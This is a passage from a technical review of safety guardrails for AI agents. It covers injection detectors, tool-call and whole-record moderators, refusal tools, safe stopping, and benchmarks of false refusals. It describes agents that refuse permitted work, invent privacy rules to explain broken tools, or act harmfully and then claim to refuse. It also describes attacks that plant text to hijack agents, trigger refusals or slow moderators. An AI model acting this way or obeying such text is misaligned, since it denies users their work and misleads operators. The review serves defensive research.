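Li and Liu's detector, InjecGuard, started with the same bias. They trained a first version and then gave it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so flagging one had to reflect a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, and the researchers added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Wrong flags on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent, and attack detection rose from 76 to 77.4 percent. A standard method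 for removing such biases reduced wrong flags about as much but lowered detection by ten percentage points.

The comparison favors InjecGuard because the same model, given the same prompt, wrote both the detector's extra training sentences and the test sentences. NotInject is also easier than the problem it is meant to represent, because its sentences contain suspicious words but no attacks. A detector could score perfectly on it and still flag every newsletter that prints a sample injection.

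In 2024, AgentDojo tested ProtectAI's detector, which had flagged 43 percent of the NotInject sentences, inside a working agent. The detector read every tool result, and any flag stopped the agent. GPT-4o completed significantly fewer tasks with the detector when nobody was attacking, so AgentDojo concluded that it had too many false positives. Many of the other defenses tested increased the number of tasks completed without an attack, probably because they reminded the model what the user had asked for.

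Recent general-purpose guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found no wrong flags from its own model, LLaDA-Guard, or from Google's ShieldGemma. For several others, the rate rose with the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8 percent of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5 percent. These low rates are weak evidence that the guards handle injection well, because general-purpose guards mostly look for harmful subject matter. Llama Guard 3 also made almost no wrong flags in Li and Liu's test, but it missed more than 70 percent of the attacks.

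*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from the AI company Mozilla.ai, tests ten dedicated injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and tables. PIGuard did best overall, catching 96 percent of the attacks in emails and 94 percent of those in tables, but its precision implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the benign items. Sentinel flagged only about 6 percent of the benign items and caught 82 percent of the email attacks, but it caught just 2 percent of the attacks in tables, a weakness that testing only on email would have missed.

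The benign items in Mozilla.ai's test were prompts written for chatbots, while the attacks were inside emails and tables. The test therefore doesn't measure how often these detectors flag innocent emails, the rate that matters for an assistant that reads a mailbox.

### The proposed tool call

A moderator at the third point reads the tool's name and the details the agent filled in, such as a recipient and a message, before the program runs the call. It can stop a harmful action whether the cause was a malicious user, an injection or the agent's own mistake. Mention is also easier to distinguish from use at this point, because an assistant that only includes the phishing email in its summary makes no suspicious call. The moderator has a specific action to block if the assistant tries to open the link and enter a password.

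The details of a call often matter more than which tool is called. *Agent Action Guard* (Vadlapati, 2025) gives the example of an agent that uses an ordinary messaging tool to send "You will regret crossing me." A rule that allows or forbids the whole tool would treat that message the same as a lunch invitation.

Vadlapati trained a small classifier to label proposed calls as safe, harmful or unethical. It sits between the agent and its tools, so it can block a call before the tool receives it. The best version was right 90.32 percent of the time, but the whole dataset had only 123 examples. The score matches 28 correct answers out of 31, so one more mistake would have lowered it by about three points. The experiment shows that a fast check is possible, but it provides little evidence of how well the check would work on a real agent's calls.

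Agents in these experiments sometimes carried out a harmful action and then wrote, "Sorry, I can't comply with that." A moderator that read only the final message would have counted this as a refusal, but a check on the tool call would have caught the action.

General-purpose judges did badly at checking an agent's choice of tool in Mozilla.ai's tests. The company tested two judges, GLIDER and FlowJudge, on 13,054 conversations in which an agent had chosen a tool. The judges had to decide whether the tool existed, suited the request and had all the information it needed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate, GLIDER scored 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised FlowJudge's score to 0.5, but its verdicts changed from run to run.

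In one case, a user wanted to look up a car's speeding record, and the agent made the correct tool call. Over three runs, FlowJudge rejected the call, approved it, and rejected it again. In the first run, its output stated that all the necessary information was present, then marked the call down for missing information. Mozilla.ai points out that neither judge was built for this task. The test also covered faulty calls, not malicious ones. But a moderator that can't tell whether a call matches the request will struggle to tell whether it is dangerous, because dangerous calls often don't match the request.

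False alarms here typically involve powerful actions that the user wanted. Suppose the worker reads the summary and says, "Forward the phishing email to the security team." The agent proposes to send an email containing a fake notice and a malicious link. Without the worker's instruction, the call looks just like an agent spreading the scam. A moderator therefore needs to see at least the instruction and the call.

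The delay grows with the length of the task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDoG 1.5* that long tasks often involve dozens or even hundreds of sequential tool calls. Over 100 calls, a 50-millisecond check on each adds five seconds, and an eight-second check adds more than 13 minutes. A developer can save time by checking only calls that send, delete, pay or otherwise change something, and not those that only read.

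Limiting an agent's tools leaves fewer calls to check. In one AgentDojo defense, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any outside material. To summarize email, it needed only the tool for reading messages, so an injection couldn't make it send one. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 7.5 percent. The defense can't help when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as in 17 percent of the test cases.

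### The whole record

A moderator at the last point reads the instruction, the tool calls, the results and the agent's draft reply. It can spot harm that builds up over several steps, each of which looks reasonable alone. For example, an agent might read a customer list, save part of it to a file and then attach the file to an email for someone outside the company.

AgentDoG, a family of moderators from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, works this way. It labels a record unsafe if the agent did something unsafe at any step, and safe if the agent met a malicious instruction and refused it, ignored it or otherwise handled it properly. Under this definition, a moderator should pass the inbox example if the assistant warns about the phishing email and flag it if the assistant opens the link.

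The laboratory tests moderators on ATBench, which contains 1,000 agent records, 497 of them unsafe. The table gives the published detection rates and the false-positive rates calculated from the published precision.

| Moderator | Unsafe records detected | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0 (4 billion parameters) | 88.9% | about 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | about 40% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) | 80.3% | about 35% |
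| AgentDoG 1.5, variant "4B-U" | 75.7% | about 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | about 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8% | about 1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | about 1% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard missed nearly all the unsafe records, although both moderate chatbot text reasonably well. They were trained to detect harmful language, but an agent can do harm while using polite language. The newer AgentDoG models flag far fewer safe records than version 1.0, but they also miss more unsafe ones, so only part of the change is an improvement.

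Among the models that detected most unsafe records, even the one with the lowest false-positive rate, 19 percent, would stop almost one safe job in five. Real traffic should produce fewer false alarms, because the safe records in ATBench are difficult on purpose. Many contain a real attack that the agent handled correctly, so the model has to judge from the whole task whether the agent acted on the attack or only encountered it. Most agents see few such cases in ordinary work, unless their job is to read security reports or sort suspicious email.

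Liu and colleagues also connected AgentDoG 1.5 to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had it check the record once, just before the reply. They chose this point because checking after every tool call would add delays, and because the common agent programs all let developers add a check there. With the 4-billion-parameter version, unsafe replies fell from 9 to 3 in 16 financial tasks, from 109 to 70 in 260 attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions and settings, and from 33 to 15 in 35 cases involving private or dangerous content. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better in those 35 cases, leaving 14 unsafe replies, but stopped none of the leaks of hidden instructions. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this experiment, so it doesn't show how many good replies the guardrail would have withheld.

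The paper's delay of less than a second is only the time until the moderator's first word. AgentDoG 1.5 writes an analysis before its verdict, and the program can't release the reply until the verdict arrives. At the published speeds and lengths, the whole check takes about 8 to 10 seconds. Users would mind that wait after a quick question, but few would mind it after a ten-minute task.

A check at the end can withhold a reply but can't undo an action, which is its greater weakness. The researchers drew the 35 cases from a larger collection and had to leave out many of the original attacks because the damage happened before the reply. The success rates they report therefore apply only to harm that a final check could still prevent. They recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, limits on permissions, and human approval for risky actions.

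In the inbox example, the moderator has the best chance of avoiding a false alarm at this point because it has the most information. It can detect that the assistant reported the phishing email instead of following its instructions. But it is also least able to prevent harm at this point. If the assistant has already entered the worker's password on the fake page, blocking the summary only hides what happened.

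### Refusal as a tool call

A moderator outside the agent's own decision-making runs all four checks. A developer can also give the agent a refusal tool that ends the run and records a reason when the agent calls it. This is a model refusal, but other software can recognize it as easily as a predefined refusal.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method for training agents to use such a tool. At each step, the agent writes a plan. It can then write a safety check on matters such as possible harm, changes to permissions and whether the action is reversible, or skip the check if the step is routine. Finally, it calls a tool, gives its answer or refuses.

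The researchers had no labels for the right decision at each step, so they trained by comparison. The agent attempted each task four times, and a language model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, up to 3 points. The full reward was

reward = comparison points + format points − max(0, (*L* − 400)/400).

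The agent earns up to 2 format points for output that a program can read. *L* is the number of tokens in a turn, so a turn of 600 tokens loses half a point. Training then made the agent more likely to repeat its behavior from attempts that scored above the group's average.

Comparing attempts in pairs provides information that grading them separately would not. If a judge marked all four attempts "appropriate", they would get equal scores and the agent would learn nothing from them about safety. A judge comparing two attempts can still favor one that refused before touching any data over one that read private files first.

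The table shows results before and after the researchers' changes. They trained the last four models. They couldn't train GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they only added the refusal tool and instructions for using it. The first two columns come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent. The other two come from Agent Security Bench and show how often an injection in a tool result succeeded and how many benign tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

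| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Injections that succeeded | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 → 92% | 0 → 19% | 67 → 27% | 89 → 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0 → 91% | 0 → 24% | 3 → 2% | 98 → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87% | 13 → 15% | 40 → 33% | 90 → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 → 89% | 13 → 23% | 46 → 43% | 44 → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88% | 43 → 19% | 28 → 39% | 78 → 91% |
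| Qwen3-30B | 98 → 98% | 34 → 39% | 30 → 18% | 84 → 79% |

With the tool, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing more than 90 percent, but they also began to refuse about a fifth of the benign ones. The initial refusal rate of zero probably overstates the change for GPT-5. Its harm score was already only 0.11 out of 1 without the tool, so it can't have been completing most of the harmful tasks. With the tool, the score fell to 0.06.

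Training affected the other models differently. It cut the share of benign tasks Phi-4 refused from 43 percent to 19 percent, but the model also refused fewer harmful tasks, and more injections succeeded against it. After training, Qwen3-4B completed nearly twice the share of benign tasks on one benchmark but refused more benign tasks on the other. The method seems to correct each model's worst weakness, but it often makes the model somewhat worse in other ways.

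Small differences in the table could be chance, since each row for a trained model comes from one training run. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings, its refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75 to 94 percent. The drop in its benign task completion also looks accidental, because all six repeats completed at least 90 percent of those tasks.

The written safety check seems to matter more than the refusal tool alone. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with the tool but not the check refused 59 percent of harmful tasks, compared with 87 percent for the version with both. It also refused fewer benign tasks, 7 percent compared with 15 percent, so the check made the agent more cautious in general.

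The effect on running time differed between the models. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a safety check on 72 percent of its turns, and its turns on benign tasks grew from 124 to 182 tokens. Qwen3-4B almost never wrote a check, and its turns shrank from 1,172 to 262 tokens, possibly because of the length penalty.

A refusal tool can't replace an outside moderator, because the same model reads the hostile text and decides whether to refuse. An injection that gets the model to forward invoices has also gotten past the refusal check. Even with the tool, GPT-4o followed 27 percent of the injections in tool results.

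Agent Security Bench treats a higher refusal rate under attack as an improvement, even though each refusal also ends the user's legitimate task. If an assistant called the refusal tool when it reached the phishing email, the worker would get no summary, as might also happen with a detector on tool results. The worker would at least get a reason and, if it was well written, would learn which message to avoid.

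## What a stop does to a task under way

False alarms add up over an agent's task, as they do over repeated checks on a streaming answer. If each check has the false-positive rate *f* and the checks are independent, a benign task gets through *n* checks with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false stop is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per check | 50 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
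|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% | over 99.9% |

If each task involves 200 checks, keeping false stops below 1 percent of tasks requires a false alarm rate of about 0.005 percent per check, or one in 20,000.

Longer tasks also have more finished work to lose. Suppose there is one check per step, each check has a 0.1 percent chance of falsely stopping the task, and a stopped task has to start over. Averaged over all tasks, including those that never stop, the first false stop erases about 1.2 finished steps in a 50-step task and about 17.5 in a 200-step task. Making the task four times as long therefore makes the expected loss nearly fifteen times as large.

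### Why false stops cluster

The formula treats each check as independent, but false alarms concentrate on certain kinds of work. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a moderator that judges each step an agent takes, sorted the moderator's 307 false positives by hand. Benign uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6 percent. In another 25.7 percent, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. An audit in *Agent MechSuits* (2026) found that a different guardrail, AGrail, erred mostly when agents were reading error logs, listing files or deleting specific files with permission. According to *TRACE* (2026), many false positives come from mistaking security vocabulary, such as "webshell" (a program for controlling a web server remotely), for an actual violation.

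When false alarms cluster in one kind of task, a guardrail stops fewer tasks overall but stops most tasks of that kind. Suppose 1 percent of tasks concern server security, where each check has a 10 percent false-positive rate, and the other 99 percent never cause a false alarm. The average rate per check is 0.1 percent. With 50 checks per task, the independence formula predicts that the guardrail will stop 4.9 percent of all tasks. It actually stops about 1 percent, including 99.5 percent of the security tasks. The formula therefore overstates how many tasks are interrupted and doesn't show that some users can hardly finish one.

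Flagged text that stays in the conversation adds to the clustering of refusals, because every later call sends it to the moderator again. Anthropic designed its fallback system to account for this. After a refused request goes to another model, the company's servers send later requests in that conversation straight to that second model for about an hour, because the original model would predictably refuse them too.

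Someone also has to find out whether a stop was justified. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4 to 57.9 percent of alarms were for safe runs across four combinations of test set and safety monitor. A person who investigates these stops will therefore often find nothing wrong.

### Actions left half done

Stopping an agent can be less cautious than it seems, because the agent may already have changed something. A chatbot's refusal rarely leaves anything broken. Suppose a garden shop's agent handles an order for rat poison. It charges the customer's card $40, and its next call should record the order. Before that call, the moderator stops the agent because the conversation contains the word "poison". The customer has now paid for an order that the warehouse will never receive. This outcome is worse than refusing before the charge, which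 would have lost the shop one sale, or letting the agent finish, which would have lost it nothing.

A program must clear the flagged history before it can continue, but this may delete the agent's only record of the charge, so a new run could charge the card again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or an outbound request.

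Clearing the prompt may not even clear the model's own state, because servers keep intermediate results from earlier text to save computation. In 25 of 63 cases in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, results left over from an abandoned branch of a conversation changed a protected decision, although the request no longer included that branch's text.

Developers have three main tools for recovering from an interrupted task. A checkpoint is a saved copy of files or other data that a program can restore. A reversible step is one with an exact undo, such as renaming a file. A compensating action makes up for an earlier step without erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces compensating actions to the "saga pattern" that database researchers described in 1987. It also proposes working out, before a task begins, how much of it an agent could reverse.

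*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines these techniques in a program that sits between an agent and its tools. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The program lets the bookings go through immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email, which can't be unsent, and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the program cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

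The researchers tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks from a retail benchmark, making tool calls fail at random 30 percent of the time. Atomix finished 57 percent of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects, while most alternatives managed between 0 and 7 percent. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work did almost as well, at 53 percent, a difference of one task. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is in handling actions that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

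These experiments simulated broken tools, not refusals, but the design suits refusals well. An agent whose conversation has been flagged may be unable to clean up after itself, because its next call may also be refused. In Atomix, ordinary software runs the cancellations, so the cleanup doesn't depend on the model. It still relies on a developer having described each tool correctly, including how to cancel its effects.

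*Cordon* (2026) goes further and holds all of an agent's external actions until the system has validated the whole task. That would prevent the garden shop's problem, because neither the charge nor the order would take effect alone. But later steps sometimes need the real result of an earlier one. For example, an agent can't quote a booking number before it has made the booking.

Recovery remains hard when a task touches several systems. *DART* (2026) lists three ways undoing part of a task can go wrong: the program undoes the wrong step, invalidates later completed work, or rolls back past an irreversible action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) calls coordinated rollback across databases, files and online services an open problem, especially when several agents work at once and undoing one agent's changes must not erase another's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents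 with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

### Stops that don't stop

A guardrail may also report that an agent has stopped while one of its actions is still running. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested pausing, canceling and timing out in six widely used programs for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five can pause an agent to ask a person for approval, but in all five, if the agent had requested two actions at once, pausing one did not hold back the other. A person could therefore reject a plan after part of it had happened. Khan also found actions that took effect after a cancellation or timeout, and actions that ran twice when a paused agent resumed.

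In Khan's tests with real language models, an action went through despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Everyday use is probably safer, because the models made their changes one at a time on more natural customer-service tasks. Khan did not test refusals, but a guardrail that ends a task through the same cancel function would have the same faults, and the operator might believe a payment had been blocked when it had gone through. Khan's fix is a separate gate that every outside action must pass, which added about a millisecond per change.

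### Stopping a machine in motion

IEC 60204-1, an international safety standard for industrial machinery, defines three stop categories. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three in the American standard NFPA 79. The rough equivalents for software agents in the right-hand column of the table are not part of either standard.

| Category | What the machine does | Rough equivalent for a software agent |
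|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once, so the stop is uncontrolled | Kill the program in the middle of a step |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Complete or undo the current pair of changes, then withdraw the agent's access |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps power | Pause with access intact until a person decides |

According to Schneider Electric, the right stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. wenglor's *Stop Category* says that categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for emergency shutdown, but not category 2, because it leaves the machine powered. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robots stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop.

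When a language model controls a robot, a refusal only stops new commands. It does not by itself produce any of these stops, and the robot's other software determines what the arm does next. Suppose the arm is pouring boiling water when the moderator flags the task. Cutting power might make the arm drop the kettle, and freezing the arm would leave the water pouring. The arm should tilt the kettle back, put it down and only then lose power, which is a category 1 stop. A developer has to program that movement in advance, because a model that has been cut off can't plan it.

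Stopping safely is harder for a robot that has to balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor-written article in Machine Design, points out that a walking humanoid robot falls if its motors lose power, and the fall may be more dangerous than the original hazard. ISO, the international standards organization, is reviewing a draft safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

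The garden shop's agent also needed a category 1 stop, in which software either records the order or refunds the payment before shutting the agent out, but it got something closer to category 0. Anthropic's hosted service for agents resembles category 2, because the session goes idle after a refused turn. This preserves the session, but the customer still has no order until someone notices.

### Refusal in robots

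Robots that run on language models seldom refuse mid-motion on their own. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 percent of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18 to 25 percent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, models that controlled the gripper's position refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

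Of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came after the task had begun. In 11 of those 12, the sign of danger was already visible in the first camera image. The models seem to check for harm at the start and rarely afterward. A separate guardrail can keep checking, but that makes it more likely to stop the robot partway through a task.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured this tradeoff with 300 safe and 300 dangerous household tasks in a simulated home, where GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The table compares the robot without a guardrail and with four of the guardrail arrangements they tested. The last column is an average over five kinds of attack.

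| Guardrail | What it checks | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, text only | The plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but made the robot almost useless. It checks every action, which probably explains part of its false-positive rate. Independent checks that were each wrong 21 percent of the time would stop about 91 percent of safe ten-action tasks. AgentSpec also checks every action but wrongly stopped only 3.4 percent of safe tasks. It applies fixed rules, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about each action.

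Checking the instruction before any planning gave a better balance between false stops and harmful outcomes in this test. When Llama Guard read only the text of the instruction, it wrongly stopped 2.7 percent of safe tasks and cut harmful outcomes to 20.1 percent. It also intervened much sooner, after 2 to 6 percent of the time the unguarded robot took for the same tasks, compared with 51 to 115 percent for AgentSpec. By the time AgentSpec intervened, the robot had carried out part of its plan, and stopping that late in a kitchen may leave the stove on.

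Refusal training can avoid some of this by keeping the robot from starting. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a robot-control model called π0 on five families of tasks with a real robot. After training on safe examples alone, the model completed 39.6 percent of the dangerous tasks. Adding refusal examples reduced that to 0.4 percent, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0 percent before, 47.4 percent after). Completion is an imperfect measure, since a robot can begin a dangerous procedure and fail only because it drops something.

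*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) counts a household robot's run as harmful if the dangerous condition held at any step, even if the robot stopped or refused afterward. A similar rule would make sense for software agents, since refusing after the invoices have gone out does not prevent the harm.

### Refusals that get lost between components

On large jobs, a main agent often gives parts of the work to subagents, which are separate model sessions. A moderator can stop a subagent without the main agent learning of it. Suppose a main agent asks ten subagents to review one folder of code each, and the moderator stops the one that finds a serious flaw. If the connecting software passes on only the subagent's text, the main agent receives nothing for that folder and may conclude that the code there has no problems.

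Anthropic warns that one turn can produce several refusals, for example from an agent and its subagents. A fallback set up for the main agent doesn't carry over to model calls made inside its tools. The developer has to set it up again for each subagent, for background jobs, and for the code that retries failed requests. Retry code is easy to overlook, but the requests it handles are among the most likely to need a fallback.

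Tool calls can also disappear in a handover. If the moderator stops an answer partway through and another model takes over, Anthropic passes on only the text written so far. It tells developers to drop from the history any call to the customer's own tools that the first model had already written. This is harmless if the call hasn't run. But if the customer's program runs calls as soon as they arrive in the stream, the action has already happened, and the second model has no record of it and may repeat it. A program can avoid this by waiting until the turn has finished before it runs any calls.

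These failures may not appear in error logs, because Anthropic reports refusals as successes. The company recommends counting fallback-model answers and refusals, then setting an alarm on the gap between the two counts. A widening gap means more requests are ending without an answer.

### Invented safety refusals

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether agents blame safety rules that don't exist when a tool returns nothing useful. Singh built 12 imitation business tools, such as one for looking up contracts and one for medical records. Each tool reported success but returned useless data: an empty list, a blank field, an unfamiliar error code or a record with its contents missing. Each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3) handled 30 routine requests with each kind of failure, for a total of 480 runs. Singh discarded 84 runs, mostly because the agent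 had got stuck in a loop.

Another language model sorted the remaining 396 answers. In 43.2 percent, the agent admitted a technical failure. In 56.6 percent, it treated the useless data as a real result, which Singh calls fabrication. Only one answer (0.25 percent) counted as an unfaithful safety refusal, meaning that the agent blamed a rule nobody had given it. That label is doubtful because the agent cited the limits of its functions, not a policy.

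Singh then repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the agents to prioritize privacy and not share restricted information. Unfaithful refusals rose to 15 of 380, or 3.95 percent. In one, a user asked for a patient's allergy history and the agent replied that privacy and security protocols prevented access. No rule covered that record; the tool was broken. The user might waste time seeking permission, while the operator would see what looked like a working safeguard.

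These refusals were unevenly distributed. Nine of the 15 involved medical records and came from the two GPT models. Those models had only 16 medical-record runs between them, so more than half of those runs ended in a false privacy refusal. None of the 15 involved the financial or inventory tools.

The fabrication figure is less convincing. One of Singh's examples is an agent that reports "no profile data available" for a user, which is a reasonable reading if a tool reports success and returns an empty list. The four models are also old, and Singh leaves tests of current ones to later work. The labels for unfaithful refusals are more reliable, because a person who checked all 16 cases without seeing the labels agreed with 15 of them.

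An operator can often catch an invented refusal by comparing the agent's answer with the tool result. Singh proposes an automatic check that flags answers that use words such as "privacy" or "not authorized" after a tool has returned nothing. A moderator's refusal also has its own stop reason, which an invented refusal lacks. The same check would be useful for subagents, because a main agent receives an empty result when its subagent is refused, much like the agents in Singh's experiment.

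### Making an agent refuse on purpose

If certain text makes an agent stop, an outsider can try to interrupt its work by planting such text where the agent will read it. Security specialists call this a denial of service, and it doesn't require the agent to do anything harmful. A competitor might want this, or an intruder whose break-in the agent is investigating. Some website owners don't want agents on their pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found about 15,300 planted instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses and cites reports that some websites use such instructions to confuse or constrain automated visitors.

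Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made the moderator Llama Guard 3 block over 97 percent of legitimate requests by planting a short text that looked harmless. In this test, their strongest, the attacker knew the moderator's internal parameters and could alter the template that the victim's software used for every request. Few outsiders have that much access, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to an everyday risk.

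Agents are easier to stop wrongly because they read documents that strangers write. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) placed false warnings in material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. The warnings came from an unverified source and the official records showed no problem, so the agents should have carried on. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed without the warning but failed with it. The agent's own model, not a separate moderator, decided whether to stop.

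| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that urges caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini is the clearest case because, without a false warning, it completed 96 percent of the tasks under either prompt. A developer who tested the cautious prompt only on ordinary work would have seen no drop in completed tasks. GPT-5.4's results are harder to interpret because the cautious prompt also reduced its success on tasks without a warning, from 88 to 71 percent.

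The best defense in Xiao's experiments was to have the agent check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, replacing the cautious prompt with this instruction raised completion from 27 to 100 percent for DeepSeek, from 33 to 73 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 13 to 100 percent for Gemini. Forging the label that marked the source as trustworthy brought back few refusals in these tasks, because the agents still compared the warning with the records. When Xiao changed the records too, the agents stopped in at least 93 percent of cases, correctly, because the records now showed a real restriction.

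This defense works only where reliable records exist. Xiao gave agents labels for how far to trust each source, which a real system would have to determine itself. The instruction might also lead agents to dismiss genuine warnings. Xiao tested this with confidential material in seven publishing tasks per model, too few to settle the question. Compared with the ordinary prompt, leaks fell from three to two for DeepSeek and from four to one for Gemini but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4.

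Restricting what outsiders can write also helps. Xiao could not deliver the warning in 12 of the original 63 tasks, because the tools in those tasks discarded the added text. An order system that accepts only a product number and a quantity leaves little room for a planted message, though such a system can't replace email or the web.

Outsiders can also slow a moderator down instead of making it flag something. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied moderators that write out their reasoning before each verdict. Planted text made them write 13 to 63 times as much as usual, and in one multi-agent system the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. Other agents that shared the moderator also had to wait. A time limit caps the delay, but the developer then has to decide whether to block or allow the action when time runs out. Blocking it still interrupts the task, as the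 attacker wanted, while allowing it skips the check. A probe or small classifier that only computes a score is much less vulnerable to this attack because it writes no reasoning to prolong.

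## How often benign requests are refused, and who is affected

Many benign requests resemble malicious ones, so a guardrail can refuse them even when no one has planted text. Researchers estimate how often this happens by sending such requests to a model and counting the refusals.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts, which were written by hand and verified by experts, and 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of telling safe questions from unsafe ones with two examples of this type. "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" is about layoffs, while "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" sounds like a threat.

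Writing prompts by hand is slow, so later collections rely on language models. OR-Bench (2024) rewrites seed prompts automatically. CoCoNot has 379 prompts, which GPT-4 expanded from handwritten examples. FalseReject (2025) is another collection of benign requests on sensitive subjects.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, went further and bred prompts to be refused. GPT-4o rewrites a seed prompt in several ways, adding a suspicious setting, sensitive words or extreme emotion. It also gives a reason why each new version is harmless, and a second call to GPT-4o discards any version it judges unsafe. One harmless prompt of this kind asks for a recipe for a "dangerous cake that could explode with flavour". The program sends each surviving prompt *x* to Llama 3.1 8B *K* times and computes a score:

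F(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ [log P(refusal | *y*ₖ) + (λ/*T*ₖ) × log P(*y*ₖ | *x*)].

Here *y*ₖ is the model's *k*-th answer and *T*ₖ is its length in tokens. A small classifier supplies the first term, which is high when the answer looks like a refusal. The second term is high when the model was confident in its wording, and λ sets that term's weight. The program merges the best-scoring prompts into new ones and repeats the cycle. It accepts a worse prompt with probability exp(ΔF/τ), so that the search doesn't get stuck. For example, if the score drops by 0.5 and τ is 0.5, the program accepts the worse prompt 37 percent of the time.

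The resulting test has 582 prompts. Averaged over nine models, the refusal rate was 85 percent higher in relative terms than on the next most effective collection, so a rate of 20 percent would become 37 percent. The label "harmless" is the weak point, because GPT-4o wrote the prompts, argued for them and judged them. If it approved a risky prompt, the test would count a sensible refusal as a false one. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) also relies on automatic filtering. It generates a separate set of hard prompts for each model and merges them into a collection of 450,000, too many for people to check.

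Scores on these collections go out of date quickly. Lu and colleagues gave standard safety training to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. The models then refused more than 90 percent of toxic prompts but also more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. Tests of agents provide the most useful figures for recent models.

### Benign tasks for agents

GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused about a fifth of the benign tasks in AgentHarm, the benchmark used to test MOSAIC's refusal tool. But a harmful task and its benign counterpart can differ in difficulty as well as intent, and an agent that fails a task may simply lack the skill to complete it.

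Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *AgentBoundary*. They built 1,000 families of four tasks. The tasks in each family use the same tools and a similar workflow, but one is plainly benign, one looks risky but is permitted, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. An agent that reacts to appearances will fail the second and third. The table shows results on those two for some of the 17 systems tested. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

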